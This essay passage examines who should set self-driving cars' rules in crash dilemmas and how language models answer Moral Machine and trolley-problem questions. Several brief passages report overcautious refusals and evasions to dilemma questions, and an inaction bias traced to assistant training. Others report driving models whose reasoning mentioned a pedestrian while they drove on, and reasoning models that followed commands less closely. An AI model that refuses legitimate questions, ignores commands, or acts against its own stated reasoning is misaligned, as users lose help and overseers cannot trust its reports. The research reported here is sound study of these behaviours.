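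A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, has tried something between a jury and a mass vote. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how some of their team helped adapt their system to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. These voters knew the work and were affected by the results, which gives their preferences more authority than strangers' online responses. Such a group would be harder to find for cars, because almost everybody uses the roads.

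### Preference, acceptance and compromise

Awad and colleagues argue that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars that follow rules they hate. This gives a government reason to study public preferences even if it grants them no moral authority, but it is a weak guide to what the rules should be. The argument depends on what people will do, and people already ride in Waymo's robotaxis without having voted on dilemma cases. It also cannot exclude prejudice, since cars that favoured rich pedestrians over poor ones would be adopted faster if buyers wanted them.

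Savulescu and colleagues reject letting owners program their own cars, which would be the obvious policy if buyers' acceptance were all that mattered. They reject it because owners would protect themselves, their families and people like them, which would leave everyone worse off. They would rather have governments pay people to use more ethical cars, or even compel them to. A government can therefore encourage adoption without giving in to every preference.

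Himmelreich gives acceptance a larger role. He argues that people disagree about which moral principles are true, so a rule based on someone's judgment about a trolley case is unlikely to win broad acceptance. He concludes that society needs a compromise between different values, and that this is a social choice rather than an individual one.

Keeling agrees that a good rule must be broadly acceptable, but denies that moral arguments prevent this. The best arguments for laws against theft and murder are partly moral, and nearly everyone accepts those laws. He also denies that acceptance is enough. In a strict social choice problem, a fixed procedure turns everybody's preferences into a decision, so the preferences alone determine the answer. If car ethics were purely such a problem, we would have no grounds for rejecting an immoral rule that the procedure produced, and Keeling thinks we plainly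 would have grounds. Likewise, if killing is worse than letting die, cars have a reason to respect the difference whether or not the public cares about it.

Keeling is right about this, but Himmelreich can still keep most of his view. Members of a parliament can reach a compromise without using a formula. They can argue, make concessions and change their minds, and moral reasons can affect what they agree on.

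Acceptance also differs from preference. People who lose a vote often accept the result without preferring it, because they think the procedure was fair or expect another chance. A 60% preference for a rule therefore does not show that the other 40% would accept it or that they would refuse a different one. The surveys mostly measured preferences, so they provide little evidence about the condition that Himmelreich and Keeling both endorse.

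### Whether a car should change its rules at a border

In the Moral Machine experiment, how strongly respondents favoured the young, people of high status and larger groups varied by country. Hölzer asks whether respecting these differences would require a separate version of the car's software for each country. This would be technically easy, since a car that tracks its location can switch rules the same way it switches speed limits.

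In most cases, however, switching would change nothing. The countries differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, so if two groups differ in only one respect, both countries' rules would usually spare the same group. The rules can produce different results when preferences conflict. Suppose a car must hit either two elderly people or one child, and each life has a weight of 1 in both countries. If youth adds 0.8 in one country and 1.2 in the other, the car would spare the two elderly people on the first side of the border, by 2 to 1.8, and the child on the second, by 2.2 to 2.

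That is hard to justify to the couple. Speed limits and the side of the road also change at borders, but those rules coordinate traffic and treat everyone on the road alike. Under a rule that ranks people by age, some people's lives count for less on one side of a river. National preferences may also include prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues note that in the Southern group of countries, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. A car that followed local opinion there would favour executives over homeless people.

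Variation between countries is easier to accept when the rules concern how much risk everyone should bear. One country might choose slower cars and fewer injuries, and another might accept more risk for shorter journeys. The case for letting each country decide is that most of the people at risk live there and can vote out a government that chooses badly. Visitors cannot, which is a reason for common minimum protections.

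Governments have already agreed on some common rules. Kirchmair notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the European Union followed Germany's lead in 2022. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, limits when these cars may swerve. According to Hölzer, swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake so hard that it loses control. Countries could adopt this rule without agreeing on whose life matters more. Krügel and Uhl found that people in eight countries weigh risk in much the same way, which suggests that further agreements of this kind are possible.

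Countries that wanted to follow their own citizens' preferences would also need better evidence than the Moral Machine provides. Some national samples were tiny, and Hölzer points out that too few Africans took part for a distinct African group to emerge. Governments of poorly sampled countries would have to consult their own citizens or accept rules based on answers from people elsewhere.

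## What preferences language models bring to these choices

A car's preferences could come from a language model as well as from voters, governments or ethics panels. A language model learns to predict text that people have written, and its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. The model may end up favouring a child over a pensioner, or the reverse, even if nobody decided at either stage which one a car should spare. If such a model directs a robot, as in Google DeepMind's AutoRT, or plans a car's path, it could apply a preference that neither the public nor a regulator chose and that German and European law forbids. Researchers have looked for such preferences mainly by giving models the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

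### Moral Machine dilemmas as text

Much of this work starts from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto 2023; journal version 2024). Takemoto put 50,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine website into words and asked four models which of two outcomes was better, though he gave GPT-4 only 10,000 because of the cost. Three models gave a clear answer at least 95% of the time, and Llama 2 did so about 80% of the time. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never answered.

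| Model | Strongest preferences, in order |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | More people, humans over pets, women |
| GPT-4 | Humans over pets, more people, people crossing legally |
| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians, humans over pets, women |
| Llama 2 | More people, people of higher status, passengers |

The two GPT models' preferences came closest to those of the website's human users, although GPT-4's were often stronger. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die, so it may simply have misread the scenarios.

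In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 and got almost identical results, but then found a fault in the scenarios. In the dilemmas about numbers, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the scenario, would therefore have shown an effect of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 in favour of saving more people, about as strong as the human preference for the young. The same fault would have made it appear to prefer pets to humans.

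Llama 2 responded to labels in this way. When Oh and Demberg renamed the options (A) and (B), it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed. They then balanced the scenarios and asked four open models each question in 16 formats that differed only in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three did so for 1.3% or less. This is a demanding standard, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of changing its answer at each rewording would pass for only about a fifth of dilemmas.

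Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about such dilemmas. Their results for separate factors suggest a more limited conclusion about the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, which had fairly stable preferences about species and numbers but came close to guessing between men and women. They compared its answers across three formats at a time, where guessing would produce a mismatch in 75% of cases. The mismatch rate was 16% for humans against pets, 22% for larger against smaller groups, 59% for age and 70% for gender.

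### Whether larger models are closer to people

In January 2026 Takemoto returned to the question with many more models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. Each configuration judged 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it used extended reasoning, which means working through a problem in text before answering. Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effect of each of the nine factors for every model and compared it with the human one. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ the human ones, the distance between them is

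D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

Larger models' preferences were closer to people's. The distance between them fell roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79, a model ten times as large is typically 21% closer. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large.

Size explained only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), and small models of similar size differed widely. Takemoto used published estimates for the GPT and Claude models, whose sizes are secret. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, but mostly small ones. According to the fitted equation, it reduces the distance by about 30% in a model with one billion parameters and by about 9% in one with 100 billion. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, though nearly all the models came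 out in 2024 or 2025.

Takemoto interprets the trend as more reliable moral judgment emerging with scale, but part of it may simply reflect larger models being less prone to choose by label. Oh and Demberg found less of this bias in larger models. When a model chooses by label, its measured preferences depend on how the scenarios assign groups to labels, and they can be far from human preferences. If the bias shrinks with size, that distance will usually shrink too, even if the models' views about whom to spare stay the same. Takemoto gave every model the same prompt, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. Repeating it with balanced scenarios and several sets of labels would separate them.

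### Other languages, and answers without a minority

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) avoided one of these problems by presenting every dilemma in both orders. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and tested 19 models on the six factors that concern the characters. Their score is also a distance, from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, the score a model would get if it differed from people by about 24 percentage points on every factor.

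Jin and colleagues found that most models did not do consistently worse in languages with fewer speakers, even though there is less text to learn from. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest to people overall, scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. However, its preferences varied with the language, and it gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino, for example. A manufacturer that translated a car's instructions for a new market could therefore unintentionally change whom the car favours, and the change might not match what people in that country want.

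GPT-4o mini's answers differed most from people's, mainly because they were so one-sided. It always spared humans over pets, for instance, whereas some people choose the pets. Any measure of this kind has a problem when people disagree. The website's users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of choices, an effect of 0.49. A model that agreed with this majority would spare the young every time, giving an effect of 1, so it would look far from human opinion. To match the figure, it would have to spare the older group in about a quarter of cases. Both are strange ways to represent a divided public, because always sparing the young turns a majority's leaning into a rule without exceptions, while matching the figure makes a person's survival depend on whether the model happens to imitate the majority or the minority.

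### A bias towards inaction

Some of the models' tendencies have little to do with who the people in a dilemma are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that their first study compared four models with 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

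The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that a developer had trained to be a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore seem to come from training the model to be a good assistant rather than from the human text it learned to predict. Caution may be a reasonable habit in a chatbot, which can refuse a request, but a moving car has no option that amounts to doing nothing. The habit's effect in a car would depend on how the instructions describe the options. "Stay on course" and "brake in the lane" both sound like inaction compared with swerving, but only braking slows the car.

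*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how easily such caution can be mistaken for a moral view. Himmelreich repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had found that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. When he named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o clearly answered yes only 14% of the time. When he described the case in full instead of naming it, GPT-4o did so every time. Most of the other answers to the first version were refusals or evasions, which he argues are not moral judgments. Nine days earlier, what was supposedly the same model had answered yes to that version 30% of the time. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered yes to any version.

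### What newer models agree on

Models newer than GPT-4o still respond to the form of a question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Most of the difference came from the word itself and the rest from its position in the list of answers. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of this bias, but when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, it favoured whichever label meant approval.

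Huang also had the models rate each course of action on scales, in 24 different formats. These ratings were much more consistent than the yes-or-no answers, and they agreed well with decisions that the models wrote in their own words. The newer models therefore seem to have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, though yes-or-no questions can hide those leanings. Most of the dilemmas concern whether to sacrifice someone or let someone die, so the result does not show that the models have equally stable preferences about age or gender.

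Models from different companies often agree. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models from American and Chinese developers, and all five reached the same verdict on 79. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, partly because Madur selected them for disagreement. It rose somewhat when the models reasoned first. Some of that rise may also come from the selection, since cases picked for unusual disagreement tend to show less of it on a second test.

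Madur also changed details such as race, gender and religion in ten scenarios. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three scenarios and GPT-5.5 in two. With reasoning, each changed its verdict in one. Ten scenarios are too few to establish that reasoning reduces discrimination. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models and found significant biases involving protected attributes in every model. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the dilemma, so a carmaker that switched software suppliers could change which group its cars disadvantage.

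### Preferences learned from money games

Developers can also change a model's answers about cars through training that doesn't mention cars. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players in the "rational" version's solutions maximise their own payoffs, while players in the "moral" version's solutions also give weight to what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

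The researchers then gave both versions, and the original GPT-4o, questions from the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. When a car could save ten pedestrians by killing its one passenger, all three called swerving the moral choice every time, compared with about three quarters of people. They differed more when asked which car they would buy. These are average answers from 0 to 100, for a case with 20 pedestrians:

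| Question | People | GPT-4o | "Rational" | "Moral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy a car that saves the most lives, with a family member aboard | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| The same, with a coworker aboard | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Would buy a car that protects its passengers, with a family member aboard | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| The same, with a coworker aboard | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

None of the three shows the human pattern of approving of one car and preferring to buy the other. Lu and colleagues regard the "rational" version's answers as consistent with self-interest, because it becomes less willing to buy the life-saving car when a relative is aboard. But a self-interested buyer should then want the protective car, and this version rated that car zero. Its average of 20 also comes from all-or-nothing answers. The standard deviation is 40, as it would be if a fifth of the sessions produced an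 answer of 100 and the rest produced 0.

The training changed the model's answers, though not always in the direction its designers' theory predicts. For example, a company that adjusted a model to negotiate prices and later used it in a vehicle would need to retest it on dilemma cases.

### Why the average human is a poor target

A small distance from human opinion does not show that a model has good judgment. Suppose a model matched the website's users exactly on eight factors but gave no weight to age, as German and European law requires. Its distance would be 0.49. A model that also matched them on age would have a distance of zero, but a car that followed it would break the law. Ignoring social status also increases a model's distance, although most people want cars to ignore it when a survey offers that option.

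Takemoto defines alignment as closeness to the website's average rather than to any universal moral standard, but still suggests using the trend to help decide which models are reliable enough for safety-critical work. A single distance from the average is poorly suited to that because it does not show which factors produce it. Regulators would learn more from the nine effects separately. The target should be zero for personal features, whatever the public prefers. For the number of people at risk, the target depends on whether a car may consider that number, which is still unsettled.

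Like the website's own results, the distance also gives no indication of how a model would weigh one person's risk against another's.

### Answers and actions

A model's opinion about a dilemma may also differ from what it does when it is in control, and some recent tests try to separate the two. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for instance, uses cases about reporting someone's wrongdoing to distinguish what a model calls right, what it predicts people would do, and what it decides itself.

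*ABHBench* (2026) has the model play an android in dilemmas from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* and assesses its choices using criteria inspired by Asimov's laws. Three quarters of the models behaved significantly differently when the same dilemma came with images instead of text alone. This makes it hard to predict a car's behaviour from a written questionnaire, because a car works from camera images. Models with extended reasoning did not consistently do better, and they followed commands less closely. In Takemoto's tests, by contrast, reasoning brought models' choices closer to people's.

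Designers could try to override a model's own preferences by writing a ranking of harms into its instructions, much as a rulebook ranks a planner's rules. *CORDA* (2026) describes a test of this that compares ten models' choices with and without such a ranking, in urgent and unhurried versions of each scenario. But the test uses written dilemmas, so a model could follow the ranking perfectly there and still fail to apply it on the road, like the driving models that mentioned a pedestrian in their reasoning and drove on anyway.
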